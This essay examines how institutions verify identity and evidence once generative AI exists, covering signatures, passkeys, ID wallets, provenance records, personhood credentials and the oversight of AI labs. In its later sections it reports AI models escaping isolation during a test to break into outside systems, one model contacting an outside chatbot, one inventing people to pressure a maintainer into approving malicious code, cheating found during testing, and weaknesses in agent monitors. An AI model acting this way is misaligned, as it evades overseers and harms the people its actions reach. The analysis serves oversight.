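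If a thief changes the message and the new hash is 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The thief could easily break this toy version by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11, which is enough to work out the private key. Real RSA keys use a number with more than 600 digits, too large for any publicly known method to factor on existing computers.

Even a perfect clone of the customer's voice doesn't help a forger, because he can't get the key from a recording. He has to steal the key or trick the customer into using it.

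The bank also has to know whose key it is. A customer can register a key in a branch, but strangers need an organisation they both trust to sign a certificate, a short statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or company. Anyone who relies on the certificate is trusting that organisation to have checked.

A signature shows who vouches for a statement, not whether it is true. In the Fideuram fraud, requiring signed messages would have exposed the people posing as Intesa's chief executive and the lawyer, provided the chairman had the keys of the real executive and lawyer. But if only the chairman's payment order had needed a signature, that signature would have been valid and the money would still have gone to the fraudsters.

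### Passkeys

Most people already have a device that can sign things. A passkey replaces a website's password with a private key, which a phone, computer or password manager holds for that website alone. When the customer logs in, the website sends a random number, the customer unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone signs the number. The number is different every time, so a thief who records one login can't reuse it.

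Passkeys also protect people from fake websites. A customer may type a password into a convincing copy of their bank's site, but the browser offers a passkey only to the address it was made for, so the customer is protected even without noticing the fake.

The weakest point is usually the process for restoring access after someone loses their phone. If a bank lets callers replace a lost passkey after a voice check, a fraudster can skip the cryptography and call the helpdesk with a cloned voice. A fraudster can also persuade customers to log in and make the transfer themselves, as in many existing scams.

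Passkeys reveal little about their users, since each website gets a different public key and the fingerprint stays on the device. But they exclude people who have no suitable device or who share one with someone they don't trust. They also give companies such as Apple and Google a larger role, because many people rely on those companies to back up their keys.

A bank can use a passkey to recognize a returning customer, but not to verify a new customer's identity. A fraudster opening an account in an invented name can create a passkey as easily as anyone else.

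### Government identity wallets

A bank can verify a new customer's identity by using a digital signature from someone who has already checked it. For example, the customer could present a mobile driving licence, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a digital representation of the physical one. Unlike a photograph of a licence, it contains data that the issuing state has signed, and a passport's chip also contains signed data.

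The holder can prove one fact on the licence without revealing the rest. In the common design, the state makes a separate hash of each fact, such as the holder's name, their date of birth and whether they are over 18, and signs the list of hashes. To prove their age, the holder reveals only "over 18" and the shop checks that its hash is on the signed list. The state mixes a random number into each hash so that the shop can't work out the date of birth by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and looking for a match. The phone also signs a fresh random number, so a copy of the file is useless without the phone.

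*Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports that people can now use these licences to prove their identity to Login.gov, the sign-in service for US federal agencies. The government presents this partly as a defence against deepfakes. By March 2026, 20 states and one territory offered mobile licences. About 71.5 million people could get one, and about 8 million of them (11%) used one.

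*Mobile IDs are an 'easy sell,' but state leaders urge more education* (Teale, 2026) also describes uptake as relatively low. One likely reason is that there are still few ways to use the licences, as NIST (2026) noted in November. Low uptake gives businesses little reason to accept the licences, which in turn gives customers little reason to get one.

The European Union has tried to solve this by law. Each member state must offer its residents an identity wallet, an app that can hold documents such as an identity card, driving licence or education record. Public services must accept the wallets from the end of 2026 and some private companies, possibly including banks, from the end of 2027, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from the responsible Estonian authority. Using a wallet is voluntary.

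EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, and most will miss the deadline. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had delivered one. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a senior Latvian official said in December that practically no country would be ready and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The two accounts may differ on whether an uncertified app counts.

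Germany plans to launch its national digital identity wallet on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Estonia, which already has electronic identity cards, opened its tender only in May 2026 and expected to take about a year to sign a contract.

Part of the delay comes from security. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as saying that no security standard for the wallets was likely to be available by the end of the year. ENISA had published a draft certification scheme, and Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, says the agency opened a consultation on the draft in April 2026. Releasing an insecure wallet could do more harm than a delay, because a thief might be able to impersonate its owner everywhere the wallet is accepted.

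Even a secure wallet depends on how the state decides who gets one. If people can enrol with a selfie and a photograph of their passport, a forger can use a deepfake to get a genuine credential in someone else's name. Enrolling people at an office, or reading the passport's chip, makes this harder.

Wallets also carry a larger privacy risk than passkeys. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the system could make Europeans easier to track. This could happen, for example, if the phone shows the same signed list of hashes to a pharmacy and a dating site. The two can then compare lists and see that they share a customer, even if neither learned a name. Issuing many single-use copies of the list prevents this, unless the issuer and both businesses share their records. Once proving identity takes one tap, websites that never needed a customer's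 name may also start asking for it.

Manaila and Tullis explain that a private company can provide an EU wallet if the member state certifies and recognises it. The state still has to run the records behind it, and people missing from those records, such as some migrants, can't get a wallet from any provider. People without a smartphone need another way to prove who they are, so businesses will have to keep an older check that forgers can also use.

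### Recording where a file came from

A wallet can show who sent a video but not how it was made. Provenance records, which are signed data about a file's origin and edits, are meant to provide that information. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a record that may include the time, place and model of camera, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record with a private key. The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. The program checks the camera's record, notes that it was valid, lists the edits, adds a hash of the new picture and signs a second record. When a newspaper publishes the picture, a reader's app checks that the picture matches its hash, that nobody has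 changed the record, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the app can show a badge and the picture's history.

The reader usually can't check the original picture, because the published file contains the camera's record but not the uncropped image, and so relies on the editing program to have checked it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so someone has to decide who goes on the list of trusted signers. The coalition does this through a certification programme that also covers time-stamping services (C2PA, 2025).

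C2PA says these records can't show whether content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged arrest just as it would sign one of a real arrest, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

### How provenance records fail

The easiest attack is to remove the record. This also happens by accident, because many websites compress images or convert them to another format. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that either change breaks the match with the hash, even if the image looks the same.

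One remedy is to hide a faint pattern, or watermark, in the image itself. The watermark carries a number that an app can use to find a copy of the record online. It survives ordinary compression, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image.

A forger can also get a false picture signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an ordinary phone cannot verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor. Building the signing into secure hardware next to the sensor would stop a forger from feeding it an AI image directly, but the forger could still display the image on a good screen and photograph it. The camera did capture that light, so its record would be accurate but misleading. *Origin Lens* (2026) lists screen capture, a closely related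 trick, as an open problem for signed provenance. A depth sensor might detect that the scene is flat, but many genuine photographs, such as those of documents and posters, also show flat scenes.

A fake signed with a stolen or misused key does more damage than an unsigned one, because people are likely to trust a file with a valid signature more. A manufacturer can revoke a key's certificate, but that works only if the software reading the file checks for revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

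The standard makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking an online service about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that software could reveal much less by downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead, but the standard forbids this.

They also found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without the tools detecting it. They were able to change the location in a signed photograph on a Google Pixel 10 Pro because the phone stores the location outside the protected part of the file, so that owners can delete it later. These faults are serious when a court case depends on where someone was at a particular time.

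Records can expire too. A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Young and colleagues of Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, are more optimistic. They think a record made in a secure environment and backed by a watermark can give high confidence. But they agree that conventional cameras without an internet connection can't provide that confidence, and they expect attackers with a government's resources to defeat every current method. A party to a dispute under draft Rule 901(c) could still use a valid record as one piece of evidence, alongside the device and a witness.

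An accurate record can also be misused. A politician who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could have an aide change a few leaves in the background with an AI editing tool and repost it. The new record would correctly show that AI had altered the picture, and many people would take that to mean the picture was fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and suggest that apps show which part of the picture changed. That would help readers who look beyond the label.

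### What a missing record means

A missing camera record proves little about whether a file is fake. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 videos are fake, and that none of the fakes has a valid camera record.

| Genuine videos with a record | Genuine videos without one | Fakes among all videos without a record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 495 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |

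When only 5% of genuine videos have a record, a video without one is hardly more likely to be fake than any other. Even if 99% had one, a video without a record would only be about as likely to be fake as genuine.

Genuine videos without records would come disproportionately from people with old phones and from people who removed the record because it might identify them. Someone who films police violence may have good reasons not to publish the time, place and phone model. The standard doesn't require the creator's name, but the other details may be enough to find that person.

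New laws should make provenance records more common. Young and colleagues report that, from January 2027, California will require large online platforms to keep provenance data where feasible and show it to users. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders sold there will have to offer an option to include provenance data in recordings, starting with devices produced in 2028. But users will be able to leave the option off, and many older devices will stay in use for years.

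California requires providers of AI generators to mark what their systems produce. But a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real, since a forger can remove the mark or use a model that doesn't add one.

### Proving that the sender is one real person

An agency that receives 20,000 comments mainly wants to know whether they came from 20,000 people, and may not need anyone's name. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and other researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations proposed a way to show this in the paper *Personhood Credentials*.

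A personhood credential has to meet two requirements. The issuer gives each person only one, and nobody can connect a person's use of it on one website with their use of it on another, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

To get one, a person would go to an issuer, such as a government office, and show that they are real and haven't already enrolled. Their phone would create a secret number, and the issuer would sign a credential linked to it without seeing the number. When the person comments on a proposed rule, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It would also send a tag:

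tag = hash(secret number, name of the rule)

If the same person comments twice on the same rule, the two tags are identical, and the agency can reject the second comment or count them together. A person's tags on different rules are completely different, so nobody can use them to build a history of that person's opinions, and the agency would know only that a real person wrote each comment.

Checking that nobody enrols twice is the hard part. A government can use its population register, but the register leaves out people without papers. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and compares each scan with those of everyone already enrolled. It launched in 2023, before the proposal, and had enrolled more than 12 million people by mid-2025.

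At that size the comparison has to be very accurate. If two different people's scans matched by chance one time in a million, a newcomer would match about 12 of the 12 million people already enrolled, and the system would turn away almost every newcomer. At one in a billion, it would wrongly turn away about 1.2% of them.

World says it deletes the iris images by default, but data protection authorities have objected to the collection itself. In March 2024, Spain's authority ordered the project to stop. People can change a stolen password but not their irises. World has also given many people cryptocurrency for enrolling, an incentive that is stronger for poorer people.

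Government wallets could become a basis for personhood credentials, but they are not personhood credentials themselves. A wallet can prove that someone is over 18 without giving their name, but 20,000 such proofs might all come from the same adult. A website can prevent this by asking for a name or identity number, but then its users are no longer anonymous.

Having several credential issuers would stop any one of them from deciding who can take part in public life. But someone who enrolled with five could comment five times. An agency could prevent this by accepting only one issuer, but that issuer could then silence people by denying or cancelling their credentials.

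### Lending a credential to a machine

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is the one using the credential. Its holder can give it to an AI agent, rent it to a campaign or sell it. In 2023, people in China were already buying World credentials from sellers abroad. The North Korean job frauds relied on a similar trade in real Americans' identities.

The credential limits how many comments each person can submit, even if a machine writes them, and it puts a price on every extra fake. If people will rent out a credential for $10, a campaign needs $200,000 to submit 20,000 comments that an LLM could write for almost nothing. It also has to deal with 20,000 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

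Unlinkability makes this trade harder to police. An agency can't tell that one campaign is using thousands of credentials, because the mathematics that protects honest commenters also hides the campaign. Issuers could require a new face scan every month or tie the credential to a phone that its owner is unlikely to hand over. They could also let people cancel a credential they had sold, so that buyers couldn't be sure it would keep working. Each of these measures burdens honest holders, and frequent face scans burden them most.

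Lending a credential is sometimes harmless, such as when a disabled person has an AI agent submit their opinion for them. If the purpose is to count people, limiting each person to one comment makes more sense than investigating who or what typed it. The credential still wouldn't show that the comment was honest, because twenty thousand real people could each submit the same false claim about what a rule would cost them.

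### Making senders pay

An institution can also restore some of the cost that AI has removed. The simplest way is to charge a fee, which doesn't require the institution to recognise fakes. But a fee is unfair to people with little money, so a refundable deposit may seem better. Senders get their money back unless the institution concludes that they have abused the system.

Suppose an agency takes a $5 deposit with each comment and returns it after 13 weeks. A campaign with 20,000 fake comments needs $100,000 up front. But if it gets the money back, all it loses is the cost of borrowing it. The cost per fake comment is

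D × (i + q)

where D is the deposit, i the cost of borrowing a dollar until the refund, and q the chance that the agency identifies the comment as fake and keeps the money. At 10% interest a year, i is 0.025 for 13 weeks. Suppose q is 5%.

A commenter with no savings might have to borrow the $5 at a typical US payday lender's rate of $15 per $100 every two weeks. Few lenders would make a $5 loan, but someone who is already borrowing would need to borrow $5 more.

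| | Campaign with 20,000 fake comments | Low-income commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Paid up front | $100,000 | $5 |
| Cost of borrowing for 13 weeks | $2,500 | $4.88 |
| Deposits lost at q = 5% | $5,000 | none |
| Final cost per comment | about 38 cents | $4.88 |

The honest commenter pays 13 times as much per comment as the campaign. Raising q would correct this, but the agency would have to identify more of the fakes, which it already couldn't do. If it relied on a text detector, it would also keep some honest people's money.

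A non-refundable $5 fee would cost the campaign the full $100,000. That would stop a prankster but perhaps not an industry. If a rule would cost companies $10 million and the fake comments raise the chance of defeating it by two percentage points, the comments are worth $200,000 to those companies. The fee would probably also deter real commenters who have no savings. The agency could exempt people on low incomes, but unless applicants had to prove their income, the campaign would claim the exemption for all 20,000 fake comments.

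Deposits work better where the institution will find out later whether the sender behaved badly. A journal could keep the deposit of an author who cited a paper that doesn't exist. It can check whether the paper exists without knowing whether AI wrote the manuscript. Deposits work less well for comments that express an opinion, because there is no equivalent test for them.

Taking payments also reduces privacy, because a card payment usually links the comment to a name. That link may deter forgers more than the $5 does, since 20,000 payments from a handful of accounts would be easy to notice. It would also deter people who need to comment anonymously, and requiring payment would exclude people without a bank account. The agency would have to handle refunds, disputes and stolen cards, or pay a company to do it.

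Queues require people to spend time instead of money, which used to seem fairer because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. An AI agent can now wait in an online queue or on hold all afternoon for almost nothing, so the wait falls mainly on people without such an agent and on those who can't take calls at work.

Appearing in person is much harder to automate. If each visit takes two hours including travel, and a campaign pays people $15 an hour to attend, 20,000 visits cost $600,000. An institution can also use the visit to test what someone knows, as in an oral examination. But some people can't make the journey, and everyone who does gives up their anonymity. The institution also needs offices and staff, which may cost more than the fraud.

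People could make the visit once instead of every time. A post office could check someone's identity in person and issue a wallet or personhood credential that they can use from home for several years. Staff could visit those who can't travel. The expense is then spread over hundreds of uses. But counter staff also become worth bribing, because one false enrolment would produce a credential that passes every later check.

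## Oversight of AI companies and systems

The people who oversee AI companies rely on several of the same checks. Officials read comments on proposed AI rules, reviewers read companies' safety reports, investigators collect logs and tips after an incident, and staff approve what AI agents do. Generative AI could weaken all of these, but there is far less evidence that it has done so in AI oversight than in banks, courts or universities. Much of the concern is inferred from what happened to those institutions.

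### Consultations on AI rules

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations it published that July. It received more than 10,000 comments. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems". Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw it. A month later, the government fixed a loophole that had let one person inflate a docket's comment total on Regulations.gov, so any count from that website should be treated with caution.

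There appears to be no documented case of fabricated comments in either consultation, and no estimate of how many comments AI wrote. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the comments were genuine, because the fake-comment campaigns described earlier were discovered only after journalists or officials contacted the supposed senders.

A forger would also have had little to gain. Neither consultation was a vote, and US agencies don't usually have to go through notice and comment for a policy statement. Companies with a stake in AI policy can write under their own names. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, complains that large technology companies wrote the Action Plan and benefit from it, which checking commenters' identities would not change.

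Agencies can also use AI to answer comments. A detailed reply used to show that somebody at the agency had thought about the argument. According to Skerry, a student advocacy group has alleged in court that the US Education Department appears to have used AI to review and respond to comments. She quotes a legal commentator's concern that the law treats "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". An agency writing AI rules could use AI in the same way, although the allegation doesn't concern AI rules.

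### What a long safety report shows

Companies that develop advanced AI publish reports on how dangerous their models might be. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a specialist can research and write three pages a day, a report of that length would take 62 working days, so even a sceptical reader could once have concluded that someone had spent about three months on the subject.

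If a model can turn a few notes into a polished draft in an afternoon, readers can conclude very little from how thorough a report looks. Anthropic's staff may have spent far more than three months on their report, but another company could spend two days on one that looks just as thorough and takes outsiders just as long to read. Outsiders then cannot distinguish careful companies from careless ones, just as employers cannot distinguish strong applicants from weak ones when everyone's cover letter is good.

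An admission that makes the company look bad is better evidence of sincerity. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier (screening software) that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it raised its assessment of one kind of chemical and biological risk. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had good reason to leave this out. But it might admit a few small faults to seem candid, so minor admissions are weaker evidence.

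Careful prose can also contain mistakes that only a reviewer finds. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model, in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's sample size and wording. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

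Readers couldn't have repeated METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders may have less time to notice a problem in one model before a more capable one replaces it.

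Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August report, which had public and private versions. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above 2 |
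| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | 1.97 on one leading indicator |
| METR's own assessment, November | Around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The public wording was accurate, but it made the company sound more confident than it was in private. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a factor of 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

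These figures don't all measure the same thing. METR's figure of about 2 covers all causes of faster progress on well-specified tasks, relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the extra speed is divided in that proportion, AI alone would account for a rate of about 1.8, still below 2. METR's figure is also for October, when Anthropic had newer models than in its August report.

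The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

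Access to internal data helped METR rule out some explanations. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible, whereas someone who knew only about released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to normal. METR could also say with confidence that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but outsiders could not check either point.

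METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

### What the redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

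The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, which puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate. But other reasonable calculations give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's conclusion therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see, though that evidence might settle the matter. News coverage was shorter still, with AP (2026) summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

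Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing which research had paid off. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic had faced this problem before, when it explained a jump in the abilities of its Mythos Preview model. It called its interviews with the researchers involved its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

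This affected METR's earlier reviews much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Redactions were heaviest when METR had seen the most, so giving the evaluator more access did not ensure that the public got better evidence.

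Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR, much as an employer trusts an employee who refers a friend. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its AI models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It had the right to say when a redaction mattered and used that right, which is some evidence of independence.

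Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Congress could then confirm or dispute METR's judgement without publishing anything useful to Anthropic's rivals, although the public would still have to rely on someone else's word.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has said it wants to make its evidence more structured. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

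OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's precautions from training to public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company says it may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

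| What OpenAI says | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| It publishes test results for its most advanced models | The model, to repeat the tests |
| It trains those models without an internet connection | Access to its systems |
| It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | A timed test at the company |
| Models must pass a review before wider use | The review records, including any failures |

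Readers can't check any of these claims from the document alone. The 35-second figure is still more useful than general assurances about safety, because a test could prove it wrong. But it counts only the time after someone gives the order. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI published these less flattering times itself, which makes the rest of its account somewhat more believable.

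Many claims about safety can't be tested like this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that someone could clearly verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass. An auditor who confirms that a company ran the test it described therefore hasn't shown that the test is a good one.

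Even when a safety report describes a good test, no outsider can confirm that the model tested is the one people are using, or that a published transcript is complete (Tang 2026, *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*). Tang compares this with software whose components each have a published hash, so that anyone can check they have the right version. A hash could show that two model files were identical, but not that the company had used the same instructions and filters around them.

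OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will work in a secure environment at the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

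*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own policy, because telling the public about that is not dangerous.

Specific written answers from an AI company can still be useful even though an LLM can draft them in seconds, because they commit the company to more than a vague paragraph does, and a former employee could later expose a false answer as a lie. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers increased its confidence. OpenAI has also published a governance framework to match new requirements in California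 and the European Union, and a false statement in that framework may carry more legal risk than one in a blog post.

These methods work best when the company is broadly honest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of that report. METR said at the time that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

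### Evidence about incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

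A log is usually text, so it has always been easy to alter. AI makes it easier to invent thousands of consistent entries. That probably won't raise much doubt about whether this attack happened, because OpenAI admits it did. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigations, and Hugging Face can keep its own records. A forger would have to make several sets of evidence agree, including some held by people with no reason to help.

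The harder questions in the lawsuit will probably be what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and whether they did enough. A message warning a manager about weak controls could be very important, but anyone can fake a convincing screenshot of one. California can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over the original, then compare it with the copies held by everyone else in the conversation. A journalist who receives the screenshot from an anonymous source can't do that, so the company could benefit from the "liar's dividend" by dismissing a genuine screenshot as fake.

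Regulators could also receive too many tips to investigate. Suppose a regulator can look into 50 tips a year. If it receives 40, of which 20 are genuine, it can investigate them all. If it receives 1,000, still with only 20 genuine, and picks 50 at random, it will find one genuine tip on average. There appears to be no record of an AI regulator receiving so many tips. A regulator could reduce the risk by letting people prove that they work for a company without giving their names, although the company could still work out who sent a tip if only three people knew about the problem.

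Genuine logs can mislead by leaving things out. One safeguard is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. The company could rebuild the chain afterwards, but if it had sent the latest hash to an outside body every day, the rebuilt chain would not match those hashes. This would make it hard to rewrite the record after an incident. It wouldn't help if the system had recorded something false or had not detected the incident.

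Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July, so the system may have missed incidents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A log without alerts is therefore limited evidence that the agents behaved. If a party relied on an AI monitor's findings in court, a judge might have to consider the monitor's reliability, which is the subject of draft Rule 707.

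Any OpenAI employee can propose publishing an incident, and the company's safety advisory group decides when staff disagree. Employees can therefore raise problems, but the company still chooses what to make public.

### Approvals sent through an agent

Many organisations treat an email from a manager's account as the manager's approval. Such an email used to mean that either the manager had written it or somebody had broken into the account. Now an AI agent with permission to send email from the manager's account can write "approved" without a break-in. Signing messages doesn't solve this if the agent can also use the signing key.

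Calling a manager back to confirm a payment has a similar weakness, because the manager may let an AI agent take calls, perhaps in a copy of their own voice. The caller could then confirm the payment with the same agent that requested it. This is an inference from what agents can do, and there appears to be no documented case of a company losing money this way.

An AI model has already made one documented attempt to obtain approval with false identities. Anthropic said that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented people to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. As in the Fideuram fraud, several false contacts could make a request look independently supported, but here a model created them without a criminal directing it.

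For important decisions, an organisation can require an approval that the agent can't give. The manager might have to confirm the exact payment on a separate device that the agent can't control. Meeting in person also works, if the decision is important enough to justify the delay.

People soon stop reading approval requests if there are too many. A manager who gets 200 a day and spends two minutes on each needs 6 hours and 40 minutes. At five seconds each, it takes about 17 minutes, and the organisation still has a complete record of human approvals. An auditor could detect this from how long people took and how often they refused. It would be better to ask for approval only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

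### How AI can help overseers

AI also lets small regulators and members of the public do things that only large organisations could do before. A charity with two employees can use an LLM to compare a company's latest safety report with the previous one and list every threshold that changed. Someone without a lawyer can use one to write a clear comment on a proposed AI rule. Skerry notes that supporters of AI in government expect it to make regulators more effective and efficient.

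METR already uses AI in its assessments. It used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. A small team could hardly have read all that text itself. During the Anthropic assessment, METR used its free access to the company's models mostly for data analysis.

A reviewer may be relying on a company's own model to help judge that company, which is an awkward dependence. There is no evidence that this affected METR's results. A reviewer can guard against any such effect by repeating the important parts of the analysis with a competitor's model or by hand.

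Public Citizen opposes any use of AI to make rules, partly because AI can invent facts. Skerry compares AI to predictive text on a phone, which badly understates the abilities of models that can now prove major theorems. Her concern about errors is still reasonable, because a regulator that acts on an invented figure could lose in court. But staff can check the figures they intend to rely on, which takes much less time than reading everything without AI.

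AI helps outsiders most when companies publish the underlying data. A university group with the scores could rerun METR's benchmark analysis under different assumptions in an afternoon. No software would let the group do the same for the bottlenecks and forecasts that Anthropic removed.
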